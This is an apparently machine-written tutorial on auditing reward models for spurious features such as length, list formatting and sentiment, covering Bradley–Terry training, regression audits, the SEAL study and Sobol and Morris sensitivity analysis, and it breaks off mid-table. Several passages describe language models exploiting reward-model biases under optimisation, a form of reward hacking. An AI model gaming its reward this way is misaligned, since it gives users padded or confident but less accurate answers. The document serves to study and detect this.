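# Detecting the spurious features that reward models rely on

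## Reward models and what it means to rely on a feature

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, higher for better responses. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as explaining a diagnosis clearly or writing a tactful letter of condolence. The score substitutes for a human opinion, which would cost too much to collect millions of times. Because the network learns from examples of human choices, it can also learn patterns in those choices that have little to do with quality. Some reward models give higher scores to answers that are longer, formatted as lists, or confident in tone, even when the substance is no better. A language model trained on such scores then tends to produce more answers with those features.

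Saying that a reward model depends on a feature can mean several things, and each needs its own experiment to test it. How the model computes its score helps explain why.

### Training on preference pairs

Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. To record a preference, an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and picks the better one, though some datasets use another language model's choices or forum upvotes instead. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into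 one number.

A statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the choices. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

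Suppose a prompt asks about the health benefits of exercise. One response names better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and the other gives the same three benefits as a numbered list. The annotator picks the list, and a half-trained reward model scores the list 2.0 and the sentence 0.8. The gap is 1.2, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77 and the loss is about 0.26. If the annotator had picked the sentence, the gap would be −1.2, the probability 0.23 and the loss 1.46. Each training step moves the gap in favor of the annotator's choice. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. The loss depends on the two scores and on which response the annotator picked, but not on the reason for the choice.

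### Only differences within a prompt carry meaning

Adding 5 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 1.2, so the probability and the loss don't change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that any amount that depends only on the prompt can be added to every score for that prompt without changing any preference probability. The training data therefore don't determine a prompt's baseline. If an answer about tax law scores 3.1 and a poem scores 1.4, we can't tell from those scores which is better.

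Lambert uses a small table of five prompts with four responses each to show what goes wrong when someone compares reward scores across prompts. To select good responses from the table, one can take the top score for each prompt or the five highest scores overall. The overall method selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose scores are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Adding 1 to each of those four scores gives an equivalent reward model, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. However, the overall method now selects all four responses to the fifth prompt, while the per-prompt method selects the same responses as before.

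An audit that pools scores from many prompts has the same weakness. If prompts that call for long answers also have high baseline rewards, length and reward will correlate across the pool even if length has no effect on reward within any one prompt.

### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal end point of this process, in which the original probability of each response is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The rescaling cancels the prompt's baseline, but the size of the gaps between scores still affects the result. With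 β = 0.5, the gap of 1.2 multiplies the odds of the list against the sentence by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. Doubling every score raises this factor above 120 without changing the ranking.

Two reward models with identical rankings can produce different language models when used for reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty. This qualifies the claim in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) that Bradley–Terry is a common choice but not a necessary one, since a reward model only has to get the ranking right.

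Best-of-N selection needs only the ranking. It samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. The language model's weights don't change. The extra computation happens when the user asks the question, and Lambert notes that related techniques often serve the "Pro" tiers of chat products. Best-of-N is also an easy way to see what a reward model rewards, since it needs no training run. Even a small bonus for some feature can matter a good deal, because among responses of nearly equal quality the bonus decides which one is kept, and a larger N produces more near-ties.

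Data filtering uses the same generate-and-score procedure, then trains a model on the highest-scoring responses. In the successful cases that Lambert describes, developers generate 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adds another use of reward models, automated red-teaming, which is the machine search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A flaw in a reward model can therefore affect more than the language model it was built for.

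### How length and lists enter the score

A reward model's loss falls whenever its scores separate chosen from rejected responses, whatever property the scores are based on. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the training data behind several widely used open reward models. Where only one response had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A scorer that knew only which response had the list would minimise its loss on these pairs by giving the list a bonus $b$ with σ(b) = 0.655, so b = ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64. That bonus is sensible for a scorer that can't see the content, but it becomes a problem if it persists in a model that can.

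A reward model can learn to rely on a feature from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 preference pairs and removed those with the formatting under study. They trained a reward model on the rest and tested it on pairs of responses that were identical except that one had its list formatting removed. The model preferred the list version 51% of the time, which is close to indifference. They then added training pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one did not. Adding 0.14%, on the order of a hundred pairs, raised the list version's win rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%.

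Length has been studied for longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered at length, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes) and RLCD (synthetic dialogue). The preferred response was the longer one in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs respectively, a mild tilt toward length. Yet across eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. A correlation doesn't measure how much reward extra length adds, only how much of the variation in reward length accounts for. In WebGPT, little else contributed, since the reward model picked the human choice 61.5% of the time, against 55.7% for always choosing the longer response.

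A mild tilt toward length in the data can come to dominate the score because length is easier to learn than much of what else the data contains. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training and found that on most of them, the reward model never scored one response clearly above the other. Where the gap was large, the model mostly favored the longer response, including on pairs where the shorter one was labeled better. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often removed the correlation between length and reward in WebGPT, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. In RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even after balancing.

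Those were 7-billion-parameter reward models from 2023, and the direction of the effect has since become less predictable. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on short and long versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems. An older model rewarded verbosity. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, penalised verbosity so heavily that they scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

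### When reliance is a fault

A spurious feature affects the reward but has no bearing on the quality the reward is meant to measure. An experiment on the reward model can show whether a feature affects the reward, but not whether it bears on quality. Whether length bears on quality depends on what people want from an answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour more detailed responses, which are naturally longer, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for long ones. So a reward model might well be worse if its rewards had no correlation with length.

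Fein and colleagues accordingly set a narrower standard for their mathematics problems: with correctness held fixed, length alone should make no difference to the reward. Lists show how far the two halves can diverge. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, preference models picked the structured version of a response 89.5% of the time, which looks damning until one sees that for reward models this was the feature on which they disagreed least with human raters, in about 15% of cases. For vague answers and for jargon the disagreement was above 50%. (There is also a formal definition of "spurious", relative to a true reward and a fixed set of text, which needs more apparatus than the plain one.)

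### Three questions under one word

Even the first half, whether the feature moves the reward, is ambiguous. Researchers use "reliance" for the answers to three questions.

In the associational sense, a reward model relies on a feature if its scores vary with that feature across existing text. The correlation of 0.72 between length and score in WebGPT is an example. Measuring this kind of reliance requires only a set of scored responses. But longer answers may also contain more facts, and a correlation doesn't show whether the higher scores come from the facts or the padding.

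A reward model relies on a feature, in the sense of reliance as effect, if its score changes when only that feature is changed. The list test by Zhang and colleagues measures this with 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, where a 50% win rate indicates no preference. One open reward model in their study, FsfairX, scored the version with bold text higher in 95.5% of pairs and the version with emojis higher in only 15%, so a feature can raise or lower the score. Isolating a feature is difficult, however, because a response's length can rarely be changed without changing something else.

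Reliance under optimisation means that optimising against the reward increases the feature. Testing for it requires optimising, at least by best-of-N selection. In WebGPT, reinforcement learning increased the average answer length from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. Singhal and colleagues then grouped responses of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. These within-group gains made up 2% of the total gain; the other 98% came from the shift to longer answers. In Stack, within-group gains made up 53%, so the same procedure can rely on length heavily in one setting and moderately in another.

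The three answers can differ for the same reward model. If a reward model only counts correct facts, reward correlates with length because longer answers contain more facts. Padding an answer doesn't change its score, so length itself has no effect on reward. Optimisation still makes answers longer, because it adds facts. A different reward model might give a large bonus for emojis. In a collection of text without emojis, the association between emojis and reward can't be detected, even though adding an emoji would have a large effect. Optimisation will exploit the bonus only if the language model already writes emojis sometimes, because optimisation multiplies the probabilities of outputs, and a probability of zero stays zero.

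Something like the first case has happened in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model without any formatted examples, and lists had almost no effect on its scores when nothing else changed. They used it to rank a language model's own responses, then trained the language model to favour the best over the worst. The share of its responses with lists still went up. A likely reason is that the responses with lists were also better in other respects, so selecting for those also selected for lists. Lamparth and colleagues report a more harmful version, in which a penalty on length shortened the answers but made them more confident and less accurate.

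### Five ways to look

An auditor can use statistics on existing scores to measure how closely the reward and a feature move together across responses already collected. Global sensitivity analysis, which engineers use on simulation models with many inputs, treats the reward as a function of several features and estimates how much of its variation each accounts for, alone and in combination with the others. In counterfactual rewriting, the auditor has a language model change one feature of a response and leave the rest alone, then measures how far the score moves. By inspecting the reward model's internals, the auditor can test whether the network represents the feature and whether removing that representation changes the score, as Fein and colleagues did for length. Automated search finds features to test. For instance, *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 pairs of responses scored by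 one reward model and arrives at six candidate mechanisms that a language model might exploit.

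## Reading reliance from correlations and regressions

An auditor who already has a collection of scored responses can look for spurious features with very little extra work. The reward model runs only once per response, and counting words or list items takes a few lines of code. The method needs only the scores, so it works even when the developer keeps the model's weights secret. It also uses responses as language models wrote them, which avoids the errors that rewriting can introduce.

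The best argument for the method concerns optimisation. If a language model's longer responses score higher, optimisation will lengthen its answers, whatever the reason for the higher scores. Multiplying each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, the ideal end point of reinforcement learning, changes the average of a feature φ on a given prompt by approximately

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[\phi] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, r)}{\beta},$$

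where the covariance is taken over the starting model's responses to that prompt. The approximation holds for weak optimisation, and it is exact if the feature and the reward are jointly normal. Suppose length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, reward has a standard deviation of 1 point, and β is 0.5. A correlation of 0.1 then predicts 10 extra tokens, and a correlation of 0.7 predicts 70. An experiment that changes length alone can't supply this number, because it deliberately breaks the link between length and content.

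### From scores to coefficients

The auditor first chooses the features. Code can count words, headings or exclamation marks, but labeling each response's tone usually requires a language model. Counts depend partly on length because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, a very short response has no room for many exclamation marks. Dividing a count by the number of words weakens this dependence.

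The next step is to centre the scores by subtracting each prompt's average score, and to centre each feature in the same way. This removes each prompt's arbitrary baseline. Suppose three answers to a question about Australia's capital have 10, 20 and 30 words and score 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. Three answers about the causes of the First World War have 300, 310 and 320 words and score 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8. A line fitted to all six points rises by about 0.7 points per hundred words. After centring, the line falls by 2 points per hundred words, which matches the trend within each question.

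The difference is large in real data too. Lamparth and colleagues had a small language model write 64 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and scored them with five reward models. The correlation between length and reward had an average size of 0.316 when they pooled all the responses and 0.103 within prompts. They then applied a published correction for length bias, which fits a smooth curve of reward against length across the pool and subtracts it. The pooled correlation fell to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose slightly, to 0.116. An auditor who looked only at the pooled figure would have concluded the bias was gone.

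With centred data, the auditor fits a linear regression. Write $\tilde r$ for the centred reward and $\tilde\phi$ for the column of centred features. The coefficients are

$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi\,\tilde\phi^{\top}]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi\,\tilde r],$$

with both averages over the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues call this quantity linear reliance, which they define first for raw scores and then in this centred form. It is the set of weights with which a weighted sum of the features comes closest to the reward, in the sense of least squared error. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the covariance of feature and reward divided by the variance of the feature. With several, the inverse matrix adjusts each coefficient for the overlap between features, and it exists only if no feature is an exact combination of the others.

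A coefficient is measured in reward points per unit of the feature. Reward models differ in scale, so anyone comparing two models should first divide each model's coefficients by its typical spread of scores within a prompt. Responses to one prompt resemble each other, so error bars should come from resampling whole prompts.

A feature's correlation with the reward and its regression coefficient can disagree without either being wrong. Lamparth and colleagues give an example with normally distributed features in which one feature has a coefficient of exactly zero, but its average still shifts under optimisation because it is correlated with a feature that the reward model does reward. The coefficient is better for identifying what the reward model rewards, and the covariance is better for predicting what optimisation will change.

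### Why the dataset is part of the answer

Linear reliance depends on the reward model, the list of features and the dataset. The dataset matters because a real reward model's output isn't exactly a weighted sum of the listed features. If it were, the regression would recover the same weights from any dataset in which the features vary separately.

One reason is that the relationship between a feature and the score can be curved. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that one reward model's scores rise with length up to roughly 100 tokens and then flatten. This model's length coefficient would be clear in a regression on one-paragraph answers but close to zero in a regression on essays.

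Missing features have a similar effect. Take again the reward model that only counts correct facts, and let each fact earn one point. If the responses come from a terse writer who needs 25 words per fact, a regression on length alone gives 0.04 points per word. With a wordier writer who needs 50, it gives 0.02. The reward model is the same in both cases. Adding the number of correct facts to the regression would bring the length coefficient to zero, provided someone can count them and length varies for other reasons too. (When listed features rise and fall together, their separate coefficients also become unstable.)

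Any report of a coefficient should describe the text used to compute it. Two reward models are easier to compare when they score the same text and are analyzed with the same features, since any difference in the coefficients must then come from the models.

### SEAL

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *SEAL*. They used two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, each with 435 million parameters, to score the dialogues in hh-rlhf. This public Anthropic dataset contains 160,800 pairs of dialogues in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful response. The earlier model was trained on three other datasets, of web questions, summaries and synthetic instructions, and the later one was trained on those three plus hh-rlhf.

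GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, labelled every dialogue for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were target features, the values a reward model is supposed to learn from the dataset. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were spoiler features, which a reward model might learn by accident. Most labels were yes or no. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) explain in an appendix to their preprint that GPT-4 Turbo had been inconsistent when asked to rate values on a scale from 1 to 3.

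They then fitted

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon,$$

where $t(\tau)$ is 1 if dialogue $t$ has feature τ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_i$ is a separate baseline for each pair. They call $\beta_\tau$ the feature imprint. They dropped any feature that the others predicted too well (an $R^2$ above 0.8). The baseline does the same job as centring. With two responses per prompt, the regression in effect explains the difference between the two scores by the differences between their labels. A pair with identical labels for a feature therefore says nothing directly about that feature. In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo gave both responses the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the imprints of the two target features rest on the other 27%, or about 43,000 pairs.

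The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores span similar ranges, about 14 and 15 points, so the imprints are roughly comparable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an advantage of 0.81 means the later model would favor the eloquent response with probability 0.69 if nothing else differed. Training on hh-rlhf thus seems to have taught the reward model much of what its designers wanted while leaving a moderate bonus for eloquence.

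That bonus may partly be a bonus for length. None of the 19 labels records how long a response is, and Lamparth and colleagues found that an OpenAssistant reward model of the same type gives higher scores to longer responses to the same prompt. If eloquent responses in hh-rlhf tend to be longer, the eloquence coefficient includes some of the reward for length. Adding a word count to the regression would have been an easy way to control for this.

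Another number often associated with *SEAL*, 26%, is the share of all pairs in hh-rlhf for which the later reward model gave a higher score to the response that people had rejected. It does not measure reliance on any feature. It is the sum of the 18% of pairs where both the earlier and later models preferred the rejected response and the 8% where only the later model did. The abstract ties the figure to portions of the data where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human choice, but the calculation covers every pair.

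Some of these errors may be the annotators' rather than the reward models'. Among the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored one response, they matched the human choice 86% of the time when both reward models also matched it, and 34% of the time when neither did. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of model share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the human labels. Their manual checks also found that the two responses in a pair were often hard to tell apart, so even a reward model that relied on no spurious features would disagree with some of these noisy labels.

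To test whether style could change the later model's choices, Revel and colleagues had Mistral 7B rewrite a random 1% of the pairs with different vocabulary and grammar but the same meaning. They used GPT-4 Turbo's labels for the originals as the reference and analyzed only responses whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same after rewriting. Agreement with the human choice fell from 74% to 71%. A logistic regression then related new errors to changes in the labels, and only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new error rose by a factor of 1.13 when the chosen response became less positive and by a factor of 1.12 when the rejected response became more positive.

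Eloquence had no significant effect in this test, despite its imprint of 0.81. The two results don't contradict each other, because the sample was only about 1,600 pairs and a change in score doesn't always reverse a choice. The labels are a bigger worry. When Revel and colleagues repeated the labelling with two smaller language models on 1% of the data, agreement with GPT-4 Turbo was high for harmlessness and coherence, but the labels for sentiment and eloquence were in some cases uncorrelated. Sentiment, the only feature with a significant effect in the rewriting test, is therefore one that different labellers don't identify in the same way. Length dominates this literature partly because a word count doesn't depend on the labeller.

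### Length, then and now

Lamparth and colleagues trace the discovery of the length problem to 2020 work on summarisation, where the gains in human preference shrank after the researchers controlled for length. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues reported within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, which made the problem hard to ignore. Much of the later work on correcting reward models starts with length.

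In the experiment with 64 responses per prompt, the four recent reward models had weaker average within-prompt correlations than the older OpenAssistant model. Theirs were between −0.06 and 0.13 on AlpacaEval, and between −0.02 and 0.03 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. OpenAssistant had 0.17 on AlpacaEval and 0.30 on GSM8K.

Part of the drop from about 0.7 to about 0.1 in three years must come from the text or from differences among the older reward models, because even the older model is far below 0.7 here. The prompts and the language models that wrote the responses also changed over that period. An average near zero can also result from positive correlations on some prompts and negative ones on others, and some recent reward models penalise verbosity outright.

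### Confounding by quality

The main objection to inferring reliance from correlations and regressions is that good responses differ from bad ones in many ways at once. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) argue that natural responses, plotted by content and length, occupy only a thin region of the space, because content and length depend on each other. Moving from a short natural response to a long one almost always changes the content too. Comparing more natural responses doesn't help, since they all come from the same region. Kim and colleagues conclude that isolating the effect of length requires artificial responses with the same content at a different length.

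Confounding can bias the estimate in either direction. The extra facts in longer answers inflate a length coefficient, but Lamparth and colleagues also cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are unsure, adding qualifications and elaboration, and that these answers tend to be worse. On such prompts, a reward model could reward length and penalize errors, and its scores could still show no correlation with length, so a correlation of zero is weak evidence that the model doesn't rely on a feature.

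Comparing responses to the same prompt controls for everything they share, such as the topic, the difficulty and the length that the question calls for, but not for differences in their quality, which a reward model is supposed to detect.

Another reply is to control for quality directly. On mathematics problems, the auditor can check each final answer, add correctness to the regression, and test whether length still predicts reward among equally correct answers. This helps, but two correct answers can still differ in how clearly they explain the method. Most tasks that call for a reward model also have no such check, so this control is unavailable for the tasks where the audit matters most.

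An LLM judge could rate the quality of those answers instead, but Lamparth and colleagues list several studies in which LLM judges preferred longer responses. If the judge's ratings rise with length even when quality doesn't, adjusting for them also removes some of the bias the auditor is looking for. A length coefficient near zero could then mean either that the reward model does not rely on length or that it has the same bias toward long answers as the judge.

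## How variance-based and screening sensitivity analysis work

A regression on existing responses can't separate features that always occur together. Global sensitivity analysis avoids this problem because the analyst chooses the inputs. Engineers run a simulation on many combinations of inputs that cover each input's whole range, then work out how much of the variation in the output comes from each input. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, mention applications to crop forecasts, nuclear accidents and the infrared signature of aircraft. For a reward model, the inputs are the features of a response and the output is the reward.

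Variance-based methods attribute a share of the output's variance to each input. Screening methods rank the inputs more roughly but need far fewer runs.

Suppose an auditor can make the answer to a prompt long or short, with or without bullet points, and with or without emojis. Write L = +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one, and code bullets (B) and emojis (E) in the same way. Each feature takes either value with equal probability, independently of the others. The reward is 2L + B + LB, which gives these scores:

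| | No bullets | Bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | −2 | −2 |
| Long answer | 0 | 4 |

Emojis make no difference. Bullets add 4 points to a long answer and nothing to a short one.

### Why one starting point is not enough

Changing one feature of a response at a time can miss interactions between features. Lengthening a short answer without bullets adds 2 points, while adding bullets to the same short answer changes nothing, so the auditor would conclude that bullets don't matter. But removing the bullets from a long answer lowers its score by 4 points. Both measurements are correct, but each describes the reward model only near its own starting point. The lecture slides *Experimental Design for Simulation* give the example of a capture-the-flag game, in which changing speed alone and stealth alone suggests that neither matters, because the experiment misses their interaction.

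Engineers call this approach local sensitivity analysis. It needs only k + 1 runs for k inputs, as Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, but it assumes the model is roughly linear around the starting point. In *The future of sensitivity analysis*, Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) accept it for very specific circumstances but report that people use it far more widely.

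A global analysis averages over many starting points instead. It takes more runs, and the analyst generally has to specify a probability distribution for the inputs, which here is a fair coin flip for each feature.

### Splitting the variance

The mathematician Ilya Sobol' set out the full variance-based framework in 1993. It begins by writing the reward as a sum of pieces:

$$r(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots k}(x).$$

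The constant $f_0$ is the average reward. The piece $f_i(x_i)$ is the average reward when feature $i$ has the value $x_i$, minus $f_0$. The piece $f_{ij}$ is the average reward for a given pair of values, minus everything that the earlier pieces already account for:

$$f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid x_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid x_i,x_j] - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_0.$$

Larger groups of features follow the same pattern.

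In the example, the four scores in the table average zero, so $f_0 = 0$. Long answers average 2 and short ones −2, so the piece for length is 2L. Answers with bullets average 1 and answers without them −1, so the piece for bullets is B. Subtracting these from the scores leaves LB, the interaction. Every piece that involves emojis is zero.

When the inputs are independent, each piece after $f_0$ averages zero, and so does the product of any two different pieces. For instance, 2L times LB equals 2B, because L² is always 1, and 2B averages zero. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, turn the sum into a statement about variance in four steps. They square both sides, subtract $f_0^2$, take the average, and use the identity Var(z) = E(z²) − E(z)². The products of different pieces vanish in the averaging, which leaves

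$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1\dots k},$$

where each $V$ is the variance of one piece. In the example, length contributes 4, bullets 1 and the interaction 1, for a total of 6. The table gives the same answer directly, since (4 + 4 + 0 + 16)/4 = 6.

The variance split depends on the features being independent. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the products no longer vanish when features depend on one another, and that statisticians have proposed Shapley effects for this case.

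### First-order and total indices

The first-order index of a feature is the variance of its own piece divided by the variance of the reward:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}.$$

The first-order index is 4/6 ≈ 0.67 for length, 1/6 ≈ 0.17 for bullets and 0 for emojis. These add up to 0.83, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.17 of the variance.

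An auditor could report an index for every interaction too, but k features have 2^k − 1 pieces, which is more than a million for 20 features. Most analysts therefore add just one more number per feature, the total index. It is the share of variance that remains, on average, when every other feature is fixed:

$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(r)},$$

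where $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the features except $i$. With independent features, this equals the feature's own share plus the shares of all the interactions it takes part in. Length has (4 + 1)/6 ≈ 0.83, bullets have (1 + 1)/6 ≈ 0.33, and emojis have 0. The total indices add up to 1.17, because the interaction between length and bullets counts toward both.

Only the total index can justify ignoring a feature. If the reward were LB, long and short answers would have the same average reward, and so would answers with and without bullets. Both first-order indices would be zero, yet length and bullets together would determine the reward completely, and both total indices would be 1. A gap between a feature's two indices shows that it interacts with at least one other feature, but not which.

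Iooss and Lemaître's flood example shows what variance decomposition adds to a regression. Their model computes how high a river rises against a dyke and what the dyke and any flood cost. A linear regression they fitted to 100 runs accounted for 70% of the variance in cost and gave dyke height a share of 0.00. The variance decomposition gave dyke height a first-order index of 12.5% and a total index of 18.1%. The likely reason is that a higher dyke prevents floods but costs more to build, so the total cost falls and then rises with dyke height, and a straight line fitted to it is almost flat. A linear regression could miss the effect of length in the same way if a reward model gives its highest scores to answers of medium length.

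### What the indices leave out

Sobol indices have no sign. A reward of −2L + B + LB penalises length but has exactly the same indices as the reward in the example, and an auditor needs to tell the two apart.

The simplest remedy is to report the average reward at each value of the feature alongside its indices. For length, these averages are 2 for long answers and −2 for short ones. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) proposes another remedy for explaining the output of image and text classifiers. The method removes one part of the input and gives that part's total index a sign based on whether the score falls or rises. A single sign works for length in the example, where longer answers always score higher. It would be misleading if the reward were LB, because lengthening an answer would then raise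 the reward if the answer had bullets and lower it if it didn't.

The indices also depend on the relative spacing of the reward scores, not just their order. Adding a constant to every score or doubling every score doesn't change the indices, but other transformations can. If the highest score in the table were 2 instead of 4, the order of the answers would be the same and best-of-N selection would pick the same ones, but the first-order index of length would rise from 0.67 to 0.82. Francom and Nachtsheim describe an alternative, the delta index, which compares the whole distribution of the output with and without one input fixed. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the delta index unchanged, but a change in a distribution is harder to interpret than a share of variance.

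### Estimating the indices with two matrices

For a real reward model, nobody has a formula from which to compute the indices, so an auditor has to estimate them from scores. The definition of the total index suggests a slow way of doing this. The auditor would fix all the other features, vary one feature many times, compute the variance, and then repeat the whole procedure for many settings of the others. A sampling scheme associated with the statistician Andrea Saltelli needs far fewer scores:

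1. Draw N random settings of the k features and write them as the rows of a matrix A.
2. Draw another N settings independently and write them as the rows of a second matrix, A′.
3. For each feature $i$, make a hybrid matrix $A_i$ by copying A and replacing column $i$ with column $i$ of A′.
4. Score every row of every matrix.

The scheme requires N(k + 2) evaluations because there are k hybrids and two original matrices. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2020) compared this design with others that use more than two original matrices and found that the two-matrix design did better.

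Fel and colleagues use the following estimates, which go back to the statistician Michiel Jansen:

$$\hat T_i = \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(r(A_j) - r(A_{i,j})\right)^2, \qquad \hat S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2N\hat V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(r(A'_j) - r(A_{i,j})\right)^2.$$

Here $j$ is the row and $\hat V$ is the variance of the scores in A. Both formulas use the fact that half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance. A row of A and the matching row of the hybrid differ only in feature $i$, which is drawn independently for each. Half the average squared difference between their scores is therefore the variance that remains when all the other features are fixed, and dividing it by $\hat V$ gives the total index. A row of A′ and the matching row of the hybrid share only feature $i$, so half the average squared difference between their scores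 is the variance that remains when feature $i$ alone is fixed. Dividing this by $\hat V$ and subtracting the result from 1 gives the first-order index.

For example, suppose the first row of A is a long answer with bullets and no emojis, which scores 4, and the first row of A′ is a short answer with emojis and no bullets, which scores −2. The hybrid for length is a short answer with bullets and no emojis. It scores −2 and contributes half the squared difference from the original score, (4 − (−2))²/2 = 18. The hybrid for bullets is a long answer without bullets or emojis, which scores 0 and contributes 8. The hybrid for emojis scores 4, the same as the original, and contributes 0. Over many rows, the average contributions approach 5, 2 and 0, and dividing them by the variance of 6 gives total indices of 0.83, 0.33 and 0.

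The estimate for length has a standard error of about 0.04 with N = 1,000 and about 0.12 with N = 100. The estimated total index for emojis is exactly zero at any N, because each pair of scores is identical. The estimated first-order index for emojis varies around zero, with a standard error of about 0.04 at N = 1,000, so it can be slightly negative.

Iooss and Lemaître warn that estimating the index of a single input with 10% uncertainty can take 10,000 runs. Replacing random draws with sequences that fill the space more evenly sometimes reduces this by a factor of ten. Fel and colleagues used such a sequence and managed with N = 32 for 121 regions of an image, a total of 3,936 evaluations. They mainly wanted to rank the regions, which takes less precision than measuring each one's share.

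Another way to save runs is to fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, and compute the indices from that. Francom and Nachtsheim tested this on a model of metal strength with ten inputs. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave about the same indices as two million runs of a direct method, and direct methods became more accurate than the emulator only after tens of thousands of runs. For a reward model, the emulator would be a regression of reward on the features that allows for curves and interactions. The auditor can use the variance it doesn't explain to measure how much of the reward the indices leave out.

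### Morris screening

*Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (Morris, 1991) presents a method for models with many inputs, when a full variance decomposition would take too much computation. It keeps the simplicity of changing one input at a time, but repeats this from many random starting points.

The auditor picks a random setting of all k features and scores it. Next, they change one feature and score the result, then change another feature without undoing the first change, and continue until every feature has changed once. The order of the features and the direction of each change are random. The k + 1 settings form a trajectory. Each step gives one elementary effect, the change in reward divided by the change in the feature:

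$$d_i(x) = \frac{r(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_k) - r(x)}{\Delta}.$$

In the example, moving a feature from −1 to +1 is a step of Δ = 2. Two trajectories could look like this:

| Trajectory | L | B | E | Reward | Feature changed | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | start | |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | B | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 4 | L | 3 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | E | 0 |
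| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | start | |
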